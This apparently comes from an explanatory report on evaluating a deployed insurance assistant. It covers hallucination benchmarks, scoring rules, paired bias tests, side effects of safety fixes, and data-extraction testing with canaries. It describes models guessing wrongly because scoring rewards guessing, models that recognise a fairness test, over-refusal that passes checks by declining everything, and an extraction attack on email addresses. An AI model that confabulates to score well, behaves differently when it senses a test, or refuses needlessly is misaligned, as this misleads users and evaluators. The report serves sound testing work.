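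High average agreement can also hide lower agreement on difficult answers. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that a judge model agreed with human labels on 97.1% of 240 randomly chosen answers, while a simple text-matching program agreed on 83.8%. On another 60 answers, chosen because the judge and the program disagreed, the judge matched the human labels 86.7% of the time and the program 10%.

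### Legal research tools in 2024

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers advertised AI research tools that they said avoided or even eliminated hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 legal questions to three of these tools and to GPT-4, which had no legal database to search. They registered the questions in advance to guard against the charge of selecting ones the tools got wrong. The set contained 80 general research questions, 70 about law that varies by place or has changed, 30 about simple facts and 22 that rested on a false premise.

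The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claims. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

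GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026).

Many of the errors involved real sources. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it returned a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw's tool produced an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the US Supreme Court on a point of federal law, which a state court has no power to do.

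The vendors disputed the results. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, said Westlaw's tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study*, 2024). It said it used hundreds of real research questions and had two lawyers mark each answer, with a more senior lawyer settling disagreements (Artificial Lawyer, *Thomson Reuters*, 2024). LexisNexis told Law360 Pulse that its internal research had found a lower hallucination rate. It also said that it promised sound linked citations, not perfection (LexisNexis, *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*). An answer that links to a real case could meet that promise and still count as a hallucination in the study if the case doesn't support the answer.

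Sampling error cannot explain the gap between 42% and 90%, since with 202 questions it is about seven percentage points either way. Leaving out the incomplete answers raises Westlaw's figure only to 56%. The false-premise questions don't explain the gap either, because the tools did best on those. The remaining explanations are the choice of questions and the marking. Thomson Reuters based its figure on how customers use the product, and customers may ask easier questions than researchers do. A law firm would learn more from the vendor's sample than from the researchers' if it could see the questions and marks and its own lawyers ask similar questions. Otherwise, it can run its own test. Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, encouraged customers to compare the accuracy of rival products.

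The marking was approximate too. When another marker independently assessed 48 of the answers, the two sets of marks agreed 85.4% of the time. Access was also a problem, because Thomson Reuters refused the researchers' three requests to test Westlaw's tool and granted access only after they had released their first results.

Magesh and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* in 2025 but ran the questions between March and May 2024. LexisNexis had released a second generation of its tool by the time they updated the paper that June. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution for this reason. The study's percentages are more out of date than its definitions.

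### Newer results

Recent benchmarks give much more attention to whether a model declines when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measures both this and factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. In early results, models that did well on one did not always do well on the other. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes Claude 4.1 Opus as both knowledgeable and reliable, Claude 4.5 Haiku as knowledgeable but unreliable, and GPT-5.1 as less knowledgeable but consistently reliable.

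GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions correctly, the best result up to then, according to the website Live in the Future. It also had a "hallucination rate" of nearly nine in ten, but that rate covers only the questions it failed to answer correctly. It answered nearly nine in ten of those wrongly when it could have declined, which is well over a third of all the questions. By the same measure, a model that got 99% of questions right and guessed wrongly at the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%. Anyone comparing published rates needs to check the denominator.

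Other tests found frequent errors. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports average hallucination rates of 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking on a test by Fan and colleagues. Claude's rates ranged from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest model, to 60% for Opus, the largest. On Google's FACTS benchmark, the best models got facts wrong about a third of the time and search tools helped, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a summary that AI wrote and editors lightly revised.

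A hospital task is closer to the insurer's work because it involves analysing particular incidents. In *Augmenting patient safety surveillance in radiation oncology*, experts assessed four models' analyses of what caused safety incidents in radiotherapy. They found fabricated or inaccurate information in 11% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% for Grok 3, 32% for GPT-4o and 61% for o3. Yet they rated all four models satisfactory for relevance, comprehensiveness and quality of reasoning. An insurer that asked its handlers only whether the assistant's letters were good would probably miss such errors.

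Providers have since released newer models, so none of these figures is a fair estimate of what a deployer would find today. Even when the figures were new, they varied too much between models and tasks for the insurer to use one as its own estimate.

### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Some confabulation may survive because of how developers score their models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, makes this argument. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns none. Only one of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. The paper also proves that some confabulation is unavoidable after a model's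 initial training, but attributes much of what remains after later training to the scoring.

Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If p is the chance of being right, answering is worth

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

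Suppose the insurer is choosing between two assistants. One answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong, and declines to answer 25. The other gets 75 right and 25 wrong. The second is more accurate, but with a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, the first scores 55 and the second scores 0. The insurer can set the penalty by deciding how much worse a false promise of cover is than a refusal that sends the customer to a person.

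Simple arithmetic shows that scoring models on accuracy rewards guessing, but it is harder to show that this is why models still confabulate. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the evidence by testing a simple fix on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer otherwise. The figures for wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores.

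| Model | Right, before → after | Wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

The fix removed between a third and about two thirds of the wrong answers, but it lowered every model's accuracy score. A developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the fix improved the scores of all four models. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but nobody trained a model under the new rules to see whether it would confabulate less.

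Models may also fail to act on a stated penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average share of refusals from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point, though it should have produced more refusals. The four larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they would have scored better by declining every question.

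A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that an assistant declines the right questions. Instead of letting the model decide when to decline, the insurer could have software collect a confidence score and block any answer below a cut-off. Moon found that this worked better than the model's own decisions at a threshold of 0.5, when the cut-off came from the same mix of questions as the test. At a threshold of 0.75, a cut-off based on one trivia collection did worse than the model's own decisions when Moon applied it to another collection. The insurer would need to set the cut-off using its own customers' questions.

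### What the controls achieve

Giving a model the right documents appears to reduce confabulation a great deal. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the supporting passages from their question sets because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. The legal study is weaker evidence. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than the tools that searched legal databases, but the researchers had told it, "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which encourages guessing. The tools also left more questions without a complete answer. Leaving those questions out, the hallucination rate is 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 46% for Ask Practical Law AI. The insurer can measure the effect on its own assistant by asking the same questions with document search switched on and off.

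**Refusal when unsure.** Instructing a model to decline when unsure can work well on a small test. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested three older models on 50 questions, including some that the models should have declined. With such an instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered a question they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5-turbo still had a hallucination rate of 6%, which fell to 4% with a second check. The insurer needs to limit needless refusals as well as wrong answers, because otherwise the assistant could pass by sending everyone to the call centre.

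**Citation checks.** Software can easily confirm that a source exists, but the legal study suggests that this would catch few of the serious errors. Magesh and colleagues print ten of the errors from Westlaw's tool, and nearly all of them misdescribe real cases or laws. A check can even make matters worse if it removes a citation but leaves the claim. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software was suppressing citations to overruled cases, which left lawyers with no source to check for the claims most likely to be false. The insurer's citation control avoids this by blocking the whole answer.

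**Human review.** Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most accountability mechanisms in the research they reviewed were supported by argument, with little measurement of their effects, and that proposals for human oversight often fail to specify who reviews what or whether that person can overrule the system. The insurer can use the planted errors in its letters to measure how many its staff catch. If 3.75% of drafts contain an error and staff catch 90% of them, about 0.4% of letters go out wrong. If staff catch only half, about 1.9% do. Longer drafts are probably harder to review because every statement needs checking. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A reviewer may spot a clause number that doesn't exist but miss a real clause that says the opposite of what the letter claims, so the supervisor should plant both kinds of error.

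## Comparisons that change one thing: harmful bias

Two experienced claims handlers might reasonably disagree about a claim's place in the queue, because they can't look up the correct answer as they could look up whether a policy covers a burst pipe. It is much easier to agree that two identical claims should get the same priority, whoever made them. In a paired test, the tester therefore sends the same case twice, changing only a cue to group membership, such as the claimant's name, and compares the decisions.

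Economists developed the method to study employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that fictitious résumés sent to companies in Boston and Chicago received 50% more callbacks with distinctively White names than with distinctively Black names (recounted in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). Researchers now run the same experiment on language models, and a deployer can run it on its own system.

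### The insurer's 1,000 pairs

Suppose the insurer takes 1,000 past claims and submits each one twice, once under a name common in one ethnic group (name A) and once under a name common in another (name B). The assistant prioritises 500 claims under name A and 470 under name B.

| | Prioritised under B | Not prioritised under B |
|---|---|---|
| **Prioritised under A** | 440 | 60 |
| **Not prioritised under A** | 30 | 470 |

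Under the four-fifths rule, a rough guideline from US hiring, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of possible discrimination. The ratio here is 470 ÷ 500 = 0.94, well above the 80% threshold.

The ratio takes no account of the pairing. In 910 pairs the assistant made the same decision under both names. In the other 90, it favoured name A 60 times and name B 30 times. If the names had no effect, those 90 pairs should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

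(60 − 30)² ÷ (60 + 30) = 10.

Chance alone would produce a value this high only about once in 600 tests. Gao and colleagues use a slightly more cautious version of the formula, which gives 9.3. If the insurer ignored the pairing and treated the results as two unrelated batches of 1,000 claims, the equivalent statistic would be only 1.8, and the gap would seem consistent with chance.

Detecting a gap depends heavily on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs in the same proportions, 6 decisions would change in one direction and 3 in the other, and McNemar's statistic would be 1. If about 9% of pairs change decision, as here, the insurer needs roughly 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, and about 7,000 for a one-point gap.

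Some of the 90 changes may have nothing to do with names, because a model can give different answers to the same request. The insurer can measure this by submitting some claims twice under the same name. Random changes should fall evenly on both sides, so they don't create a false gap, but they can hide a real one. Averaging several runs of each version reduces the noise, but 200 claims run five times each are still only 200 claims. Gao and colleagues had a similar problem with using four pairs of candidates for each job advertisement, so they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole advertisements.

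### How large a gap is acceptable

McNemar's test can show that a gap is probably real, but the insurer has to decide whether the gap is too large. The four-fifths rule is a weak guide. Suppose the assistant recognises 98% of one group's emergencies and 80% of another's. The ratio is 0.82, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, so the assistant passes even though it misses 2% of the first group's emergencies and 20% of the second's.

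The rule's legal future is also uncertain. It comes from federal guidelines on employee selection, and in June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that those guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of the main federal law on employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law, sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. Still, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) says that the opinion doesn't free employers to stop monitoring their selection tools statistically. The guidelines concern only jobs, so an insurer that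 applies their threshold to claims does so by choice.

The insurer could start from the consequences instead. A three-point gap means that for every 1,000 claims under name B, 30 fewer get priority than would under name A. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.2 to 4.8 points. The assistant fails if the insurer requires the whole interval to lie below 2 points, but just passes if the limit is 5. The insurer can't use statistics to choose between those limits. But requiring the whole interval to fall below the limit prevents the insurer from passing by running a test too small to detect a gap.

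It also has to specify what should be equal. The insurer's queue earlier met only one of demographic parity and equal opportunity, and a better assistant might not resolve that conflict. Suppose that, in both groups, a new version recognises 90% of urgent claims and wrongly marks 5% of the others as urgent.

| | Fluent English | Imperfect English |
|---|---|---|
| Truly urgent claims | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
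| Urgent claims marked urgent | 90 of 100 (90%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Other claims marked urgent | 45 of 900 (5%) | 8 of 160 (5%) |
| All claims marked urgent | 135 of 1,000 (13.5%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| Marked claims that are truly urgent | 90 of 135 (67%) | 36 of 44 (82%) |

The assistant makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but it fails demographic parity, and an urgent mark is more reliable for one group than for the other. If u is the share of claims that are urgent, s the share of urgent claims the assistant marks, and f the share of other claims it marks, then the share of marks that are correct is

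us ÷ (us + (1 − u)f).

Even when the assistant's error rates are the same in both groups, the reliability of its urgent marks depends on how common urgent claims are in each group. If it catches some urgent claims, its marks can be equally reliable in both groups only if urgent claims are equally common in both or it never marks a non-urgent claim as urgent.

A paired test checks whether the cue itself, such as a name, changes the decision. If the assistant gives low priority to short descriptions, and people writing in a second language write shorter ones, those customers will wait longer, but swapping names won't reveal the problem. For this reason, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) combines nine measures, some paired, some comparing groups and some taking merit into account. The insurer should keep its quarterly comparison of real claims alongside the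 paired test.

### Choosing the cue

A tester can swap names without changing the rest of the claim, but a name usually signals other things too, such as social class. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for hiring, lending and medical triage, does not treat its results for Hispanic names as effects of ethnicity, because the names may also suggest that someone is an immigrant. Using many names for each group at least prevents one unusual name from deciding the result.

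Different cues to the same group can lead to different conclusions about bias. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. They signalled race through names, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. A tester using a single cue would have reached a different conclusion from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% of the time for gender.

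Names usually agreed with the majority, but they were weak signals. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with typically Black names as Black between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when users stated their race directly. A test that compares names may therefore find no gap only because the names signal race too weakly. Dialect disagreed with the majority most often. One model never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet changing the dialect affected its answers more than any other model's.

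The insurer's original worry was about imperfect English, so it should vary the English in each claim. That is harder than changing a name, because a clumsy rewrite might drop a fact, such as that water is still coming through the ceiling. Tonneau and colleagues had a native speaker review their dialect versions. The insurer could have two handlers confirm that both versions of each claim contain the same facts.

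Changing several cues at once makes a test more realistic but its result harder to explain. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in versions for men and women from six ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptions, with men described as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for instance. Every model estimated higher salaries for the men on average. In a separate test on 300 résumés, the researchers varied the descriptions independently of the names, titles and pronouns. Where the names, titles and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest.

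### Intersecting groups

Testing ethnicity and gender separately can hide a bias that depends on both. Suppose the assistant prioritises 55% of claims from men in group A and from women in group B, but 45% from women in group A and from men in group B. If the four combinations have equal numbers of claims, the overall rate is 50% for group A, group B, men and women, so neither separate test detects the bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a real example from an earlier audit, in which Black women received the worst outcomes across 42 versions of the prompt.

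The remedy is to create a version of each case for every combination, as Keita and colleagues did with their twelve. But twelve versions allow 66 comparisons between pairs of groups, and at the usual 5% threshold an unbiased system would produce about three false alarms. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.08%. The insurer's McNemar result, with a probability of about 0.16%, would not be statistically significant if it were one of 66. The insurer should therefore decide before the test which few comparisons matter most, and run a new test if any of the others gives a surprising result.

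### Bias benchmarks and realistic tasks

A deployer might instead rely on a published bias score. One of the best-known benchmarks is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which covers nine characteristics, such as age, disability and religion, and two combinations of them. According to *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), it contains 58,492 questions. A question might mention a boy and a girl and ask which is bad at maths. In the ambiguous version, the text lacks the information needed to answer, so the right answer is "unknown". The other version includes that information.

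*MASCRDM* (2026) gives the bias score for ambiguous questions as

100 × (1 − accuracy) × (2r − 1),

where r is the share of answers other than "unknown" that follow the stereotype. If a model correctly answers "unknown" to 90% of the questions and follows the stereotype in 70% of its other answers, it scores 100 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 4. Zero means no lean in either direction. A model that picks answers at random would also score about zero, so the score means little unless the tester checks accuracy as well.

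Good scores on such questions may not carry over to other work. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared "trick tests" with realistic writing tasks. The trick tests asked, for example, whom "she" refers to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. In the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and exercises for English learners, and the researchers counted how often the models made people in each occupation male or female. The researchers applied three measures of gender bias to seven models from two families.

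Using the trick tests to pick the model that was least biased on realistic tasks worked no better than choosing at random. The middle of three Llama 2 sizes was the least biased on all three trick tests, but on only two of the nine combinations of measure and realistic task. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so the insurer could not replace a test of its claims queue with someone else's test of bedtime stories. The models are now old. BBQ was not one of the trick tests, though Lum and colleagues criticise it as equally remote from real use.

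A later experiment shows how much the setting can matter. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked models whether to interview candidates whose résumés differed only in cues to race or gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the four open models they tested showed gaps of less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and culture. Mistral Small's racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference.

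By contrast, *HALF* (2025) reports a race bias score of 0.0 for Claude 4 on BBQ. A deployer that chose the model because of that score could still have ended up with a biased hiring tool.

Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the demographic cue, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Asking models to reason before deciding removed the gap in one setting, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. So the insurer needs to run its paired test with the full instructions and documents it uses in production, and repeat the test whenever it changes them.

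### What the 2026 audits found

Newer audits disagree about the size and direction of bias. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested current models in hiring, lending and medical triage and found no clear demographic gaps. The table compares its results with those of the two other large audits.

| Audit | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14 models released from 2023 to 2026; yes-or-no interview decisions on 24,024 pairs per model for race | GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points; later models ranged from no clear gap to favouring Black names by 3.01 points |
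| Keita and colleagues | 5 mostly older models; salary estimates for 2,484 résumés | Men's estimates 0.98% to 2.82% higher |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 5 current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5; ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings in 40,726 requests | None of 36 planned comparisons statistically significant after correction |

Gao and colleagues also found that ten of the twelve later models they tested for gender bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, whereas every model in the salary study favoured men. The studies used different models and cues, and Gao and colleagues tested interviews rather than pay. An employer that used a model for both interviews and pay would need to test each use.

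Vohra and Ravikiran's result is encouraging, but it applies to short, plain prompts, mostly with the models' reasoning switched off. Karvonen and Marks found little bias under simple prompts too. On hiring rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an average penalty for Black candidates of more than 0.052 places in a list of four. Their tests of lending and triage rankings were less sensitive, so penalties of that size could have gone unnoticed. To check their method, they planted artificial gaps in the triage results and reliably recovered the larger ones. The insurer could do the same by lowering the priority of a few name B claims in a copy of its results and checking whether its analysis detects the change.

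The audit also shows that a test's design can reveal its purpose to the model. When the researchers showed models four candidates who differed only in name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. The ties make the comparison useless, but they don't show that the models were hiding a preference, because the models also ranked candidates equal when only a hobby differed. In a disguised version, where the candidates' qualifications varied and the researchers balanced the names across them, only 2% of answers mentioned fairness or bias.

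The insurer should submit the two versions of each claim separately, mixed in with ordinary claims. If the assistant ranks several claims at a time, the insurer should also shuffle their order, because position can affect rank. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, candidates at the top of the list gained 0.11 places on average, which was at least comparable to any demographic effect they measured there.

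### When every output is the same

NIST's category also covers homogenisation, or overly uniform output. A deployer can measure this in its own system by collecting outputs for a range of cases and calculating their overlap. The Jaccard index, for example, divides the number of items two outputs share by the number of distinct items across both. Keita and colleagues used it to compare the jobs a model recommended for the male and female versions of a résumé. GPT-4o-mini's top-five lists scored 0.37 on average, where 1 means identical. For letters, the items could be five-word phrases. Software can also compare letters by meaning, which catches letters that differ only in wording.

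The insurer would need a baseline, such as letters its staff wrote before it introduced the assistant, because letters about burst pipes should have much in common. Agreement is also desirable when a question has one right answer. The harm comes when customers' circumstances differ and the letters don't reflect those differences. A more direct control would be to count how many letters address the claim's particular facts, such as a disabled resident who cannot use the stairs while the lift is flooded.

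Homogenisation across companies is harder to detect. Suppose three insurers use AI to screen applications for cover, and each refuses 10% of applicants. If their decisions are unrelated, about 10 in every 10,000 people who apply to all three will be refused by all three. If they use the same model and it decides the same way for each, that number rises to 1,000. Each insurer sees a refusal rate of 10% either way, so it can't find out which situation it is in by testing only its own system.

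A regulator or trade association could find out by collecting decisions on the same applicants from all three. Every insurer has good reason to reject some applicants, such as convicted arsonists, so the comparison would have to allow for genuine risk. Using different providers might not solve the problem, because in Karvonen and Marks's experiment, models from several companies were all biased in the same direction.

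### When fixing one risk changes another

Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by locating the patterns inside each open model that distinguished Black from White and male from female, and shifting them to a neutral midpoint while the model was running. This cut the gaps to below 2.5 points and lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A deployer needs access to the model's internal workings to do this, so the insurer could not apply it to its hosted model. A deployer with that access would still need to know whether the change had made the model worse at protecting privacy or refusing harmful requests.

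Modifying a model to reduce one risk can make another worse, which *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) treats as a serious concern. The study compared 32 models that developers had modified to improve safety, fairness or privacy against their original versions, on risks the modification was not meant to address, and ran every comparison five times. Of 166 comparisons, 128 showed a statistically significant change, when chance alone would produce about eight. The other risk got worse in 83 and better in 45.

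In the 18 models that the researchers themselves modified, fairness defences made privacy worse in 14 of 17 comparisons and better in two. Safety defences more often reduced the other risks. Results also varied between models. One safety method made a small Llama model's judgements about privacy worse but slightly improved those of a larger one. Ordinary retraining does not seem to explain all of these changes. On one model, a fairness defence increased compliance with harmful instructions by 56%, while a similar amount of training on maths problems increased it by 20%.

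These were mostly small open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and the researchers did not test filters. The percentages are relative to the original risk, so a large one can describe a small absolute change. The exact figures are weak evidence about the insurer's assistant, but its own fixes could have similar side effects. Suppose the insurer tells the assistant to decline questions when it is unsure and sets a 10% limit on refusals. The assistant could meet that limit exactly and still decline 8% of questions in fluent English (80 of 1,000) and 20% of those in imperfect English (40 of 200).

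The insurer should therefore rerun its controls for every risk after a change, including the ones the change was not supposed to affect. It may have to start with smaller samples, which will catch only large shifts, and run the full tests later. A privacy control that tests only direct requests for private information can also miss an increase in risk. After one safety defence was applied to a Mistral model, the model was no more likely to comply with such requests, but an attack designed to extract email addresses from its training data succeeded 60% more often.

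## Extraction tests: personal data and copyrighted text

An extraction test tries to make a system output confidential text, or text that its model memorised during training. The insurer's assistant might reveal another customer's address, for example, or reproduce a page of a repair manual. As with other attacks, one success proves that the system can output such text, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked the wrong way.

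### Where personal data can leak from

Personal data could reach the wrong person from the model's training data, the documents the software retrieves, the notes the assistant stores about earlier conversations, or the logs. Natanzi and Tang (2026) point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that each of these sources needs its own protection. For instance, reducing memorisation does not stop a search tool from opening files that the user has no right to see.

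| Source | Example | Test | Can the insurer run it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model recites a stranger's phone number from an old web page | Plant invented records before training, then try to extract them | Only for training it does itself |
| Retrieved documents | The assistant quotes another customer's claim file | Sign in as one invented customer and ask for another's details | Yes |
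| Stored memory | The assistant mentions an illness that a different customer described last week | Give the assistant an invented fact in one account and look for it in another | Yes |
| Logs | A contractor finds whole conversations in an error report | Send an invented record through the assistant, then search the logs for it | For its own logs, but not the provider's |

The insurer's privacy control already uses invented claimants. To test document retrieval, the insurer needs two invented customers and a marker in the second customer's file, such as a reference number that appears nowhere else. Testers sign in as the first customer and try to retrieve the marker. Software can search thousands of answers for it.

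The insurer can learn more by checking which documents the search tool passes to the model. If the tool passes the second customer's file during the first customer's session, the control has failed, even if the answer never mentions the file. The threshold should be zero files. This check is easier to repeat than a test of the model's answers, because access rules should give the same result every time. Joint policies and accidents involving two customers need separate tests, because some people are entitled to see only part of a file.

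Staff can also use markers to test memory and logs. The insurer's conversation log should contain the marker, so staff need to look for it where it doesn't belong, such as in error reports and outside contractors' systems. They should search again after the date by which the insurer is supposed to have deleted the conversation. They can't search the provider's logs, so they depend on the provider to tell them how long it keeps prompts.

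### Measuring what a filter misses

A personal-data filter scans each output and holds anything that looks like a stray detail. To measure its miss rate, the insurer can plant known details in draft letters and count how many get through. The results might look like this:

| Planted detail | Planted | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account number | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| Full name | 300 | 12 | 4% |
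| Home described in words ("the blue house opposite the school") | 300 | 90 | 30% |

The overall miss rate is 11%, but that figure depends on how many details of each kind the staff planted, so the separate rates are more useful. Account numbers are easy to recognise because they have a fixed format, but a description of a house can identify somebody without containing a name or a number. Even for account numbers, the true miss rate could still be nearly 1% after a test with no misses in 300 examples.

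The insurer also needs to count false alarms. Suppose 50 of its 10,000 letters a month contain a stray name. With a 4% miss rate, the filter stops 48 and lets two through. If it also holds 1% of the other letters, staff have to check about 100 harmless ones. They may start releasing held letters without reading them, so the supervisor should plant some stray names in the held letters too.

### Planted markers and the exposure score

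If the insurer fine-tunes an open model (trains it further) on 50,000 old letters, it controls part of the training data. It can then plant markers, often called canaries, to find out whether the model memorises individual records.

A marker might read "The reference code for Orla Venn is 482913", with an invented name and a random six-digit code. There are a million possible codes. After training, the tester calculates how probable the model makes the sentence with each code, and ranks the codes from most to least probable. The marker's exposure score is

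exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

If the true code ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) ≈ 19.9 bits, the highest possible score in this test. If the model learned nothing about the marker, the code is equally likely to have any rank, so a score of at least x bits comes up by chance about once in 2ˣ tests.

| Rank among a million codes | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high if the model learned nothing |
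|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 bits | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 bit | 1 in 2 |

The insurer could plant 20 markers and fail the model if any of them scores above 10 bits. A model that had memorised none of them would fail by chance about 2% of the time. Some markers should appear once in the training letters and others ten times, because models are more likely to memorise repeated text. If only the repeated markers score above 10 bits, the insurer could remove duplicate letters and train again. If markers that appeared once also score above 10 bits, it probably needs to remove personal details from the letters before training.

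Ranking a million codes takes a lot of computation. The tester can instead compare the true code with a random sample of the others, but with 10,000 candidates the score cannot exceed 13.3 bits. The tester also needs the model's probabilities, which the insurer can calculate if it runs the model itself.

A high score doesn't mean that customers will see the code. The true code could rank first with a probability of only 1 in 10,000. That is a hundred times what chance would give, but the model would still rarely produce the code. The method also can't test a finished hosted model, because the insurer has to insert the marker before training.

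### Measuring memorised text

Copyrighted text needs a different approach, because the insurer didn't plant the books and manuals in its provider's training data. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, extraction and market substitution, which people often confuse. Evidence of one is not automatically evidence of another. Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a piece of training text. Extraction means that the model outputs that text. Market substitution, a concept from copyright law, means that somebody could use the copy instead of buying the original.

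Researchers have several ways to measure the first two:

| Measure | Calculation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match | Number of words in the longest run that appears in both the output and the original | One changed word cuts a match in two |
| Overlap | Words of the original that fall within matching runs of at least k words ÷ all words in the original | The result depends heavily on k |
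| Passage probability | p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each term is the probability of the next token given the text before it | The tester needs the model's probabilities, which hosted services often withhold |

A token is a word or part of a word. According to Cooper, researchers usually treat a match as evidence of memorisation only if it is at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. The insurer's 40-word limit for draft letters is close to that.

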